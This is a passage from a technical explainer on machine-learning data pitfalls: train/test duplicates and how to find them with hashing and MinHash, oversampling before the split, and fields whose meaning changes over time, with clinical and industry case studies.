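With two copies of everything, a model that has learned nothing about new cases scores 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%. More generally, if a share q of the test rows has a copy in training, then

accuracy = q · (accuracy on seen rows) + (1 − q) · (accuracy on unseen rows)

Suppose a model is right on 98% of rows it saw in training and 80% of rows it didn't. If half the test rows are copies of training rows, it will score 89%. If only a tenth of real cases match a training row, its accuracy in use will be about 82%.

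### What image and code studies found

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of tiny photographs that researchers have used for years to compare image classifiers. Each has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. In *Do We Train on Test Data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) trained a small network and used it to find the most similar training image for every test image. One person then inspected the pairs, starting with the most similar, and stopped after 20 pairs in a row contained clearly different images.

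This search found training-set duplicates for 286 CIFAR-10 test images (2.9%) and 891 CIFAR-100 test images (8.9%). The paper's headline figures of 3.3% and 10% also include duplicates within the test sets. Most pairs were the same photograph with a shift, a crop or a change of colour, and CIFAR-10 contained no exact duplicates. Another team had put the overlap in CIFAR-10 at 8%, so the count depends heavily on what qualifies as a duplicate.

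On CIFAR-100, a network called ResNet-110 had an error rate of 2.9% on the duplicated images and 26.05% on the full test set. Solving the formula for the unseen images gives

(26.05 − 0.0891 × 2.9) / 0.9109 = 28.3%

Barz and Denzler measured the effect directly by replacing the duplicates with new photographs from the original source. ResNet-110's error rose to 29.24%, a little above the formula's estimate, perhaps because the new images were harder than average. Across six networks, the average error rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. Duplicates had made all the networks look better, but replacing them left the networks' order unchanged on CIFAR-100 and swapped only two nearly tied networks on CIFAR-10.

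The effect was larger in Allamanis's experiments on program code. Programmers often copy whole files between projects, and in ten public collections of code, extra copies made up between 4.7% and 68.7% of the items. The creators of these collections had already removed exact copies, so the remaining copies differed in details such as comments or spacing.

Allamanis trained models on data that still contained duplicate files. He then scored each model on two versions of the test set, one that included files with duplicates in the training data and one that left them out. Because the model was the same both times, the difference between its two scores measures how much the duplicates inflated its score.

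| Task | Copies included | Copies removed |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next word or symbol | 55.1% | 49.1% |
| Predict the next name of a variable or function | 17.7% | 8.6% |
| Recover the names of variables | 55.0% | 34.4% |
| Predict the next piece of quoted text | 43.9% | 25.6% |

Names and quoted text were affected most, presumably because they are hard to guess but easy to memorize. Common symbols such as brackets are predictable in any file. In the second row, about 24% of the test files had a copy in training. If that share also applies to the names inside the files, the formula implies that the model got about 46% of names right in the copied files, compared with 8.6% in the others.

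Allamanis also enlarged the network for the first two tasks, and the gap between the two scores widened. A comparison on data with duplicates can therefore favour a large model that memorises well over a smaller one that would do equally well on new code. The stable rankings on CIFAR are somewhat reassuring, but all the networks there were large enough to memorise the whole training set.

Removing the copies from training as well made much less difference. Accuracy on names changed from 8.6% to 8.3%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose slightly from 44.7 to 46.0 for a model that suggests names for whole functions. But the system that recovers variable names fell from 34.4% to 29.4%. Allamanis suggests this happened because the system had been set up for a larger training set.

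Duplicates do not always matter much. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports that removing near-duplicates from its test sets barely changed the scores of large image models. Those models first learned from up to 300 million images and were then adapted to each test task. A copy of a test image in the first stage probably helped less than a copy in CIFAR's training set because it lacked the label the later task required.

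### Duplicates in ordinary tables

*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) compares five kinds of leakage on the same eight tables, with three types of model. Duplicates across the split inflated the AUC most for random forests. Leaked feature selection, in which developers use the test labels to choose the columns, did more harm to logistic regression and nearest-neighbour models. Duplicates probably affect random forests most because a deep tree can isolate a single training row, while a logistic regression has only one weight per column. A nearest-neighbour model that averages several neighbours also reduces the influence of the duplicate.

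The Cleveland heart-disease table, distributed by the UCI repository, is a small example of deliberate copying. The usual version has 303 patients. *Feature elimination and stacking framework for accurate heart disease detection* describes dropping six incomplete records and then tripling the remaining 297 to 891 to "increase the size of the data set". The extra 594 rows contain no new patients. If developers split the tripled table 80/20 at random, about 96% of the test rows will have a copy in training, and a lookup model will score about 98% even on coin-flip labels. Splitting the 297 patients before tripling the training rows would avoid this, although the copies would still add no information.

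In a thesis on public heart-disease tables, Simmons (2021) found duplicates and coding errors in versions on popular data sites. People who combine these tables can create more duplicates without noticing. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, warns about "Frankenstein datasets", which merge sources that may contain the same records.

### Repetition in language-model training

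Text collections for language models have both problems at a much larger scale. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a collection of 360 million web pages. One 61-word passage of wedding advertising appeared 61,036 times in C4's training data and 61 times in its validation data. In total, 4.6% of C4's validation pages had a near-copy in the training data, as did 14.4% of the validation articles in a news collection.

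These copies made existing models look better. Researchers usually score language models by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. One model had a perplexity of 10.1 on sentences with near-copies in its training data and 23.6 on the others. Lee and colleagues also trained new models with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. When they removed near-copies from C4, the share of generated text that repeated long training passages word for word fell from 1.9% to 0.2%. Perplexity on pages without copies stayed about the same.

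In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) studied how repeated training text affects learning. They filled 10% of the training text with repeats of a small sample, kept the rest unique, and measured the loss on separate text. For a model with 800 million parameters, repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times raised the loss to about that of a model half the size. Repeating a larger sample a few times, or a tiny one thousands of times, raised the loss less. They suspect that a tiny sample takes little capacity to memorise and a large one is too big to memorise, while memorising one in between uses up much of the model's capacity.

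*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found the same peak with current training methods. In the largest model, with 344 million parameters, about 155 repeats did the most damage and wasted roughly a third of the computation. The estimate of wasted computation depends on a curve fitted to only six runs, so it is less certain than the existence of the peak. Chudnovsky and colleagues also produced a similar peak in linear regression by copying rows and withholding some relevant columns. This suggests that the effect could occur with ordinary tables, though none of these studies tested real ones.

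Training for several epochs, or passes over the whole dataset, differs from duplicating some rows because every row keeps the same relative weight. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that text in a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as new text. The average value of repeated text fell to half that of new text after about four to ten epochs, and longer training runs allowed more repetition. When the amounts of unique and total text were held fixed, concentrating the repeats on fewer samples increased the loss.

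How much repetition harms a model also depends on the model's size and training settings. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found that repetition does more harm when a model is large relative to its amount of unique training data. Strong weight decay, which pulls the model's weights toward zero during training, cut their measure of this harm by about 70%.

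Repeating examples can work better than adding new ones when a trained model learns a further skill. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on worked solutions with long chains of reasoning. Training 128 times on 400 solutions led to scores 12 to 26 percentage points higher on maths and science problems than training once on 51,200. Part of the benefit came from the model learning to finish its answers. It completed 24% of them after one epoch and 89% after 32. Kopiczko and colleagues do not know what causes the rest of the benefit. The result doesn't justify leaving accidental copies in a table of loans or patients, where the model has to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

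### Finding exact copies

A program can find exact duplicates by using a hash function to turn each row into a short code. Identical rows always get the same code, so the program can group rows by code instead of comparing every pair. Developers first need to standardise number formats, capital letters and markers for missing values, and leave out fields that differ between copies for administrative reasons, such as the record number or the time of import.

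*Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a large archive of time series, used this method. It replaced every missing value with the same code before hashing, because a computer can store missing values in more than one form. For each dataset, it counted the distinct series and the test series that also appeared in training, recorded the sizes of the duplicate groups, and checked whether any group had more than one label.

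That last check only works if the program hashes the features without the label. Otherwise, two copies with different labels look like different rows. Conflicting labels may point to a labelling error. They also limit the best possible score, because a model that gives identical inputs the same prediction must get at least one of the two rows wrong.

Two rows with identical features may describe different cases. *A comparative performance analysis of ensemble learning and regularized neural networks* found one identical pair in the 303-row Cleveland table. Without patient identifiers, nobody could tell whether the two rows described one patient or two. Removing one hardly changed the results, so the study kept both. Different cases are more likely to have identical rows when a table allows fewer distinct rows. Five yes-or-no columns allow only 32, so a table of a thousand people must contain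 many identical rows.

### Finding near-copies with MinHash

A hash changes completely if a single character changes, so it cannot find near-copies. For these, a program can treat each row as a set of items, such as "age = 71" and "sex = female", and compute the Jaccard similarity of two rows:

J = (items in both rows) / (items in at least one row)

If two rows with 14 columns differ in one column, they share 13 items and have 15 distinct items between them, so their Jaccard similarity J is 13/15, or about 0.87.

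Comparing all pairs of rows is practical for a small table such as the Cleveland data, where 297 patients make 43,956 pairs. But a million rows make about 500 billion pairs, and MinHash avoids most of those comparisons.

1. Apply a hash function that gives every item a random-looking number, always the same for the same item.
2. For each row, keep the smallest of its numbers. Across two rows combined, every item is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two rows keep the same number only if that item is in both. The chance of a match is therefore J.
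3. Repeat this with many hash functions, which gives each row a list of numbers called its signature.
4. Divide the signature into r groups of b numbers. Treat two rows as a possible match if all the numbers in at least one group agree.

All b numbers in one group agree with probability J^b, so the chance that two rows become a possible match is

1 − (1 − J^b)^r

Lee and colleagues used b = 20 and r = 450, which makes 9,000 numbers per document. The same settings would treat rows with 14 columns like this:

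| Columns that differ | J | Chance of a possible match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | almost 100% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 76% |
| 3 | 0.65 | 7% |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.4% |

The choice of b and r therefore determines how similar two rows must usually be for the program to flag them as a possible match. A developer who wants to catch rows with three altered columns needs a smaller b, which also produces more false alarms. Possible matches then need a closer comparison. Lee and colleagues measured how many edits would turn one document into the other, and accepted pairs with a similarity above 0.8.

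MinHash treats 4.80 and 4.81 as unrelated items, so it helps to round measurements before comparing rows. If nearly every row has the same value in a column, such as country, that column raises the similarity of nearly all pairs, and a match in it is little evidence of copying. Matches in exact dates or in measurements with many decimal places are much stronger evidence.

Even a thorough search for matching rows can miss leaked answers. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) searched the training data of Tabula-8B, a language model for predictions on tables. For a dataset on women's employment, all 753 rows were in the training data with their labels, and the model's accuracy was 99.6%. For a dataset from exercise bikes, no full row matched, but the task involved matching dates to days of the week. The training data contained some of the same date and day pairs,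 so the model could have remembered those answers instead of calculating them.

### Grouping before splitting

After finding the copies, the developers give each set of matching rows a group number and assign whole groups to training or test. If row A matches B, and B matches C, all three go into one group, even if A and C differ noticeably. This makes some groups too broad, but a false match does little harm here because every row is kept. Deleting all but one row from such a group could remove real cases.

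Groups should also combine rows from the same patient or customer, as in the earlier comparison of splits. Even then, copies may remain in both training and test data because the same content can appear in different groups. In one of Allamanis's collections of Java code, 24.1% of the test files had copies in the training data after a random split. Splitting by project reduced this to 8.9%, and those copies remained because programmers had copied files from one project to another. A time-ordered split can also miss duplicates, since someone may copy an old record into a new month.

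After the split, developers can keep one row per group or use the 1/c weights within each set. *REFORMS* also recommends splitting before any other preparation, such as scaling columns, because calculations on the whole table can carry information from the test rows into training.

### Rescoring a model that already exists

If a model has already been trained and tested, developers can mark each test row as seen or unseen and report the two scores separately, along with q. In the news collection that Lee and colleagues examined, about 86% of the validation articles had no near-copy in the training data, which leaves plenty of unseen articles to score. With the tripled heart-disease table, only about seven of the roughly 178 rows in a 20% test set would be unseen, so the developers would have to split the 297 patients again and retrain.

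Memory may not explain the whole gap in scores between seen and unseen rows, because cases that people copy often may also be easier to predict. To separate the two causes, developers can train another model without the copies and score both models on the same seen rows. In a comparison of this kind, Lee and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated text did clearly worse than the original model on validation pages that had copies in the original training data, but about as well on pages that had none. The original model had therefore benefited from memory on the copied pages.

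Deduplication can appear harmful when the validation data hasn't been deduplicated in the same way. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found a higher loss after training on deduplicated text, but the validation set came from the ordinary version of C4. Someone who checked only the overall loss might have concluded that the duplicates should be restored.

It also helps to run a lookup model, which returns the label of the most similar training row. Allamanis recommends including one in any comparison. If the lookup model does almost as well as the main model, the test set may contain near-copies that the search missed.

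### Repeats that belong in the data

Some identical rows record separate events. A supermarket sells the same carton of milk to hundreds of customers a day, and without receipt numbers their rows look the same. Removing the repeats would make a sales model underestimate demand for milk. In a less obvious case from the 2018 study of code, a system that recovers variable names may receive programs containing well-known libraries it has already seen. If users want it to recognise those libraries, copies are part of its normal use. This doesn't apply to a tool that suggests code while a programmer types, because people paste copied code instead of retyping it.

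Whether to keep duplicate rows depends on whether each row would require its own decision when the model is in use. In the 50-person table, a merge created the extra 49 rows, and no doctor would assess that patient as 50 different people. A network monitor, by contrast, has to process every connection in a flood. Its operators might keep all the rows to estimate the number of alarms per day, but count each distinct attack once to measure how many kinds of attack the monitor detects.

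Real repeats still affect how the data should be split. If a lender's customers often reapply with the same details, the share of repeat applications in the test set should be about the same as the share the lender will receive. The lender can find that share by checking how many of this month's applications match an earlier one. A random split would overstate it, because a test row could match a later application in the training set as well as an earlier one.

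### Oversampling before the split

When one outcome is rare, developers sometimes oversample it by copying its rows until both outcomes are equally common. Doing this before the split creates the same problem as accidental duplicates.

Suppose a table has 950 negative cases and 50 positive ones, all with different features, and the features have no connection with the label. The developers include each positive case 19 times, so that each outcome has 950 rows, and then split the table at random into training and test sets. Each positive test row has 18 other copies, at least one of which is almost certain to be in the training set, while the negative rows have no copies. A model that predicts "positive" for any row that matches a positive training row, and "negative" otherwise, will therefore almost certainly classify the whole test set correctly. It will miss every positive among new cases,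 because their features won't match those of any positive training row.

The remedy is to split the original 1,000 rows first and copy positive cases only in the training part. Cross-validation repeats the split so that every row is tested once, and the copying has to be done separately each time. Some oversampling methods create artificial rows between two similar real ones. These methods also need to run after the split. Otherwise, an artificial training row may lie very close to a real test row, and comparing exact hashes will not detect the pair.

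Copied rows change the model's forecasts even when the data was split correctly. If 5% of the training rows are positive, copying those rows until they make up half the training data multiplies the predicted odds by 19. A case with a true risk of 5% then gets a forecast of about 50%. Dividing the predicted odds by 19 corrects this. Developers can skip the correction if they only need to rank cases, but not if a hospital will read the output as a probability.

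## Fields whose meaning changes over time

When the invented hospital reversed its triage scale, the column kept its name and still held whole numbers from 1 to 5. Software that checks only names and types would not have detected the change. The people who make such changes often work in another part of the organisation and may not know that a model uses the field.

### Kinds of change

A change of units alters every number in a column. British laboratories used to report HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes, as a percentage, and in 2011 they finished switching to millimoles per mole. The threshold for diagnosing diabetes went from 6.5 to 48, which represents the same level in the new unit. A decision tree that still split at 6.5 would put every patient on the diabetic side of the split.

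A new code system can change what categories cover as well as what they are called. American hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) on 1 October 2015. *External validation of existing dementia prediction models on observational health data*, a 2022 paper, cites this switch as one reason records from before and after a date may not be comparable. Codes that look alike can also have unrelated meanings. ICD-9 codes beginning with E850 mean accidental poisoning by painkillers and similar drugs. In ICD-10, E85.0, which many databases store as E850, is an inherited disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the organs.

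New recording software may store the same measurement under a different identifier. When a Boston hospital replaced its intensive-care system, CareVue, with MetaVision in 2008, the identifier for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045 (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, 2019).

Default values can change what a field records. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025), a guide for people who build hospital models, describes a nurse who does a task at 09:12 and records it at 11:31. The software fills in the planned time, 08:00. Once a ward adopts this default, the time field shows when tasks were scheduled instead of when they were done. In a model's training data, the entry would also appear to be available at 08:00, although the nurse did not make it until 11:31.

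Some features are computed later for training than in use. According to the same guide, hospital staff may revise a patient's procedure codes after discharge, when they prepare the bill. Old records contain the revised codes, but a live model receives only the codes staff have entered so far. The field then differs between training and use even if nobody changes the software.

### How often a value occurs and what it means

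Let Z be a patient's real urgency, X the triage code and Y the label, which is whether the patient needs intensive care. If the code tells us nothing about the outcome beyond what it reveals about urgency, then

P(Y | X = x) = sum over all z of P(Y | Z = z) · P(Z = z | X = x)

A flu outbreak brings in more urgent patients, so a code of 5 becomes more common. As long as each code stands for one level of urgency, a 5 still predicts what it did before. Reversing the scale changes the last term of the formula, because a 5 is now given to patients with a different level of urgency. A better treatment changes the term before it, because equally urgent patients now have better outcomes.

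The outbreak is a case of covariate shift. Statisticians call a change in P(Y | X) concept shift, which includes both the reversed scale and the better treatment, although the remedies differ. Subtracting the old triage codes from 6 puts the whole table on the new scale. Recoding cannot correct for the new treatment, so the hospital has to wait for new outcomes before it can retrain. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical sepsis model. The model's developers try a standard correction, giving more weight to training rows that resemble the new ones, but performance hardly improves. The paper argues that a statistical description of a shift may not identify its cause, so developers need to map how the data arise.

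A single change in practice can affect both how often a value appears and what it means, as a new rule on lactate tests would for the −1 in the lactate column. For this reason, *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) treats changes in when and what staff record as a separate type of shift. A new form can also be mistaken for a change in the patients. *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of forecasts of clinical assessments, warns that a new version of its questionnaire inflates the apparent shift in one item about infections.

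### Intensive-care records across a change of software

The Boston records are available to researchers as the MIMIC-III dataset. To protect privacy, the public version shifts each patient's dates to between 2100 and 2200, so most studies could only split the patients at random. Nestor and colleagues obtained the real years, 2001 to 2012. They used data from the first 24 hours of 21,877 intensive-care stays to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care, which 7.4% did, or stay more than three days.

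In the main experiment, they retrained each model every year on data from all earlier years and tested it on data from the next. They compared logistic regression, a random forest and two neural networks that read the data hour by hour. One of the networks, GRU-D, has a built-in way to handle irregular measurements. Each model received either 181 raw measurements, identified by the software's own ID numbers, or 68 clinical concepts. Experts had built the concepts by matching measurements across the two systems, converting them to common units and averaging them.

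The table shows the results for predicting death. The drop is the fall in AUC from the first test year to the worst later year.

| Model | Average AUC, raw | Average AUC, grouped | Largest drop, raw | Largest drop, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (neural network) | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (neural network) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

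With raw measurements, performance fell rapidly in 2008. Most models did not recover quickly, even though each retraining added records from the new system. GRU-D began to recover after about two years.

The switch changed the meaning of an empty cell, although a recorded heart rate of 90 meant the same in both systems. Before the switch, a gap in column 211 meant that nobody had recorded a heart rate in that hour. Afterwards, column 211 was empty for every patient, however ill, and column 220045 had no earlier data for a model to learn from. Nestor and colleagues also told the models whether each measurement was present and how long ago staff had last taken it. This probably made the models' predictions worse after the switch, because anything they had learned from gaps was now misleading.

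For length of stay, grouping cut the random forest's largest drop from 0.10 to 0.03. But grouping also raised logistic regression's AUC for predicting death from 0.71 to 0.85 when the years were mixed at random, so part of the benefit comes from having fuller columns. Most of the loss in performance also did not show up on the random split, where the random forest had an AUC of 0.82 on raw data, compared with 0.76 when tested year by year. With grouped data, the two figures were 0.86 and 0.85.

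Automatic methods did less well. Matching measurements through a medical dictionary helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but the performance of the random forest and the LSTM did not recover. The expert mapping takes work and applies only to these two systems. It also merges measurements that a doctor might want to keep apart, such as glucose from a finger prick and glucose from a laboratory sample.

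### Clinical models since then

The switch to ICD-10 caused a similar problem. In 2023, *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* tracked a neural network trained only on patients up to the end of 2013. Its AUC for predicting heart failure and stroke declined gradually, then fell rapidly between October and December 2015.

Grouping codes into broad categories may not solve this problem. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) used 239,246 admissions to the same Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. ICD-9 has about 13,000 codes and ICD-10 about 68,000, so the team mapped both to a common set of broad chapters. They then trained a separate model for each year and tested it on every year. The models did best when the training and test years fell on the same side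 of the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10. In the mapped data, circulatory diseases had become less common and vague symptoms more common, while the death rate stayed level.

Perhaps this result differs from Nestor's because of what the fields describe. Heart rate is the same quantity in any software, but a new edition of a disease classification can move a condition to another chapter. The timing is less certain because the public data gave only three-year periods, and the year assigned to an admission could be off by one. Fernández-Narro and colleagues also report a significant association between changes in the data and changes in model performance. However, their test grouped only 12 consecutive years, and any two series that each change once near the middle would tend to produce a significant result.

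A model's performance can fall for reasons other than a change in its fields. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied a score that ranks more than five million US veterans by their risk of death or a hospital stay within 90 days. Among the 10% of veterans with the highest scores, the share who died or were hospitalized in that period fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores. Nineteen inputs, including telephone consultations and office visits, had shifted in frequency. Retraining the model without them did not reduce the decline.

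The published counts suggest that precision fell because the outcome became rarer, dropping from 3.76% of veterans to 2.97%. The tenth of veterans with the highest scores contained 48% of all cases in both years, so precision in that group was 0.48 × 3.76/10 = 18% in the first year and 0.48 × 2.97/10 = 14% in the last. The score found cases about as well as before, and an alarm on the 19 inputs would have led its developers to look for the cause in the wrong place. However, fewer hospital stays during the pandemic need not mean that fewer people were ill, so the meaning of the label may have changed.

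Some models perform about as well after a change as before it. In *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, Kim, Schwede and colleagues (2025) ran a model in Stanford's live record system to predict whether a genetic test for blood cancers would find a mutation. During the study, an update changed how the system named medications, and the laboratory added genes to the test. The AUC was 0.77 on live patients and 0.76 on the older records. The model relied mainly on age, earlier diagnoses and blood counts, which may have protected it. But the confidence interval for the live result ran from 0.66 to 0.87, so the study can't rule out a considerable loss in performance.

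### A −1 in Google's training data

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google checks the data that feeds its models. Its motivating example is an outage in a system that retrained its model on new data every day.

1. The system logged each live request with the features the model had used. It later joined these logs with the outcomes to make the next training data.
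2. An engineer changed the code that served requests. For some of them, the new code set a whole-number feature to −1.
3. The model accepted −1 as a number and went on making predictions, though less accurate ones for those requests.
4. The faulty records entered the next training set. Training ran without an error, since −1 is a valid whole number.
5. The new model learned from the faulty values and continued to do worse on the affected requests. This would go on until somebody found the bug.

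Daily retraining, meant to keep the model up to date, adapted it to the faulty records. Repairing the code then creates a second change, because the adapted model starts receiving correct records.

### Checking incoming records

Google's first check is a schema, a written description of what each field should contain. It can specify the type, the share of records in which the field must be present, how many values a record may have and which values are allowed. A schema that requires only a whole number accepts −1, so rejecting that value takes a further rule, such as a minimum of zero. In one Google product, a text field was in lower case in live requests but had capitals inside the words in the training data, and a list of allowed values exposed the mismatch. After the team converted the training data to lower case, the model improved measurably.

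The second check joins training and live records by request number and compares them field by field. Suppose the live record shows that a customer had three earlier purchases, but the training record, computed that night, shows four. Both numbers are plausible, and the two columns may have almost the same distribution. Only the joined comparison shows that the training pipeline counted a purchase made after the prediction.

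The Google Play app store provides the best evidence that mismatches between training data and live data matter commercially. Its team found features that were present in the training data but missing from the live logs. In a controlled experiment, removing the mismatch raised installs from the store's main page by 2%. This is one success at one company, so it doesn't show how often comparing training data with live logs reveals a problem worth fixing.

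The third check compares how often each value occurs, either in training and live data or in two successive batches. The measure is the largest change in the share of any single value:

d = largest value of |p_old(v) − p_new(v)|, over all values v

For example, suppose a feature counts a customer's recent searches, and −1 normally stands for an unknown count. A bug then replaces the count with −1 in one request out of 14, chosen at random.

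| Value | Old share | New share | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0% | 9.0% | +7.0 points |
| 0 | 40.0% | 37.1% | −2.9 |
| 1 | 30.0% | 27.9% | −2.1 |
| 2 | 18.0% | 16.7% | −1.3 |
| 3 or more | 10.0% | 9.3% | −0.7 |

Here d is 0.07. If the team sets a limit of 0.05, the check raises an alarm and identifies −1 as the value responsible. The check would miss the bug if only one request in 50 were affected, because the share of −1 would then rise to just under 4%. Comparing successive batches also raises the alarm only once. On the second day, −1 has a share of 9% in both batches and d is zero, so the team also needs to compare each batch with a fixed reference period.

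Zinkevich and colleagues considered and rejected the chi-squared test, a standard way to decide whether two samples differ by more than chance. When they altered 10,000 of 100 million points, the test raised an alarm in seven of ten trials. The alarms were technically correct because the data had changed, but a change to one point in 10,000 would rarely affect a model.

The trouble is that the test becomes more sensitive as the data grow. For two samples of n rows each, the statistic for a value whose share changes by δ is roughly

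χ² = n · δ² / (2p(1 − p))

where p is the average share. At the usual 5% level, anything above 3.84 counts as significant. If −1 rises from 2.0% to 2.1%, χ² is 0.25 with 10,000 rows and 25 with a million. The measure d is 0.001 in both cases, so a limit on d keeps its meaning as the data grow. Someone still has to choose the limit, and in small samples chance alone can exceed it.

### Fewer false alarms at Meta

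Setting a separate limit for each feature becomes impractical when there are tens of thousands of features. A daily test that wrongly flags 5% of unchanged features would produce about 500 false alarms a day on 10,000 features. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) report in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* that Meta's engineers had abandoned an earlier tool because they had to tune its thresholds by hand. Meta also used schema checks, but they missed many faults.

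Their method, GATE, works on daily summaries instead of the raw data.

1. For each feature, store six statistics a day: the share of rows with a value, the mean, the standard deviation, the number of distinct values, the share of the most common value, and the distance between that day's distribution and the previous day's.
2. Subtract the average of the last seven days from each statistic and divide by its standard deviation over those days. The result, a z-score, measures how unusual today's figure is.
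3. Group features whose statistics tend to move together, and average the size of the z-scores within each group.
4. Compare today's list of averages with earlier days. Raise an alarm if today is far even from the most similar days that had no known fault.

Comparing with individual days prevents an ordinary Saturday from looking like a fault, if the history includes other Saturdays. Grouping related features prevents a hundred of them from counting as a hundred separate warnings. In the Google outage, the share of rows with a value would not have changed, because −1 is a value, but the mean or standard deviation might have changed.

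Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on two content recommendation systems, using about a month of data from each. They counted a day as bad if the model's loss rose, its probabilities became unreliable or clicks dropped sharply. At a threshold that caught 90% of the bad days, GATE's precision was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method. The ratio was 2.9 in the first system and 1.3 in the second, where about half the days were bad, which made a correct alarm easier.

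Only 17% to 33% of days in the first system were bad, depending on the definition, so the larger gain rests on roughly five to ten days. A drop in clicks may also reflect what users wanted that day rather than a fault in the data. GATE helped engineers with one fault that had puzzled them for several days. Most of the model's 10,000 or more features looked abnormal in some way, but many of the most abnormal ones involved audio, which pointed to a bug affecting sound.

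### Classifiers that tell old rows from new

Checks on single columns miss changes in how columns relate to one another. A team can look for these with a second model. It labels each old row 0 and each new row 1, ignores the original label, and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. An AUC near 0.5 on held-out rows means that the classifier found no difference. With equal numbers of old and new rows, the best possible classifier gives a row x the probability

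P(new | x) = p_new(x) / (p_old(x) + p_new(x))

In the search example, a row with −1 is new with probability 9/(9 + 2) = 82%. If the classifier looks only at whether the value is −1, its AUC is 0.5 + (0.09 − 0.02)/2 = 0.535. With 10,000 held-out rows from each period, chance would typically move the AUC by only about 0.002, so even this small increase over 0.5 is unlikely to be chance. The increase is small because the AUC averages over all rows, and most are unaffected by the bug. The rows that the classifier most confidently labels as new are therefore worth checking, as are the columns it uses to identify them.

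The team has to leave out dates, record numbers and anything else that always increases with time, since these separate the periods perfectly without showing whether a field's meaning has changed. Seasonal differences and growth in the customer base can also produce a high AUC. Comparing two older periods of similar length in the same way gives a rough idea of the normal AUC.

### A reversal that input checks miss

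Suppose a large hospital uses the triage scale from the first example, and its model predicts intensive care from the triage code alone. The invented shares below are symmetrical so that reversing the scale leaves them unchanged.

| Code | Share of patients, before and after | Intensive care, before | Intensive care, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 40% |
| 2 | 20% | 2% | 15% |
| 3 | 40% | 5% | 5% |
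| 4 | 20% | 15% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 40% | 1% |

Every code is a permitted value, so the records pass the schema check, and each code is as common as before, so d is zero. All six GATE statistics stay the same apart from chance. Training and live records agree when joined, since both hold the code the nurse entered. The average forecast is still 9.5%, which still matches the true rate. But the model now ranks patients almost exactly backwards, and its AUC falls from 0.79 to 0.21.

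A classifier given only the triage column cannot distinguish the periods either, but one given more columns might. For example, if urgent patients tend to be older, an 80-year-old with a code of 1 would be rare before the reversal and common after it. This works only when another column is related to what the field used to mean, and the lender's model in the loan example had no such column.

### Checks that use outcomes

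The simplest check that uses labels is to compare the outcome rate for each common value across periods, as in the table above. This shows the reversal soon after outcomes arrive. Under the old scale, 40% of patients with a code of 5 needed intensive care. If that rate still held, the probability that none of the next 20 such patients would need it is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. It takes roughly 200 admissions to see 20 patients with a code of 5, and the outcome is known within 48 hours.

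Smaller changes need far more cases. If the rate for a code has changed by δ from p, the difference reaches three standard errors after about

n = 9p(1 − p)/δ²

patients with that code. A fall from 15% to 12% would take about 1,275. With hundreds of values to watch, some will also differ by chance, so it makes sense to start with placeholder codes and the fields that the model uses most.

A team can also give the old-or-new classifier the outcome as an extra column. In the triage example, this raises its best possible AUC from 0.5 to 0.61. Comparing the classifier's AUC with and without the outcome helps distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in what they predict.

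Another approach is to train a model on each period and test it on all the others, as Fernández-Narro and colleagues did. The software library *dashi* (2026) produces the resulting grid of scores automatically. Its demonstration uses simulated patients with gestational diabetes whose diagnoses are entered late or wrongly for part of the time, so the fault is in the label rather than a feature. Analysts cannot distinguish the two from the scores alone, so when a period scores poorly they need to check how staff recorded both outcomes and inputs.

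A problem can be slow to show up in the AUC. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical models at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months without retraining. The calibration slope measures whether forecasts are spread out correctly. It is 1 for a well-calibrated model and below 1 if high forecasts are too high and low ones too low.

| Model predicts | AUC: validation, first 6 months, later | Calibration slope: validation, first 6 months, later | Delay before outcome is known |
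|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| A diagnosis in outpatients | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
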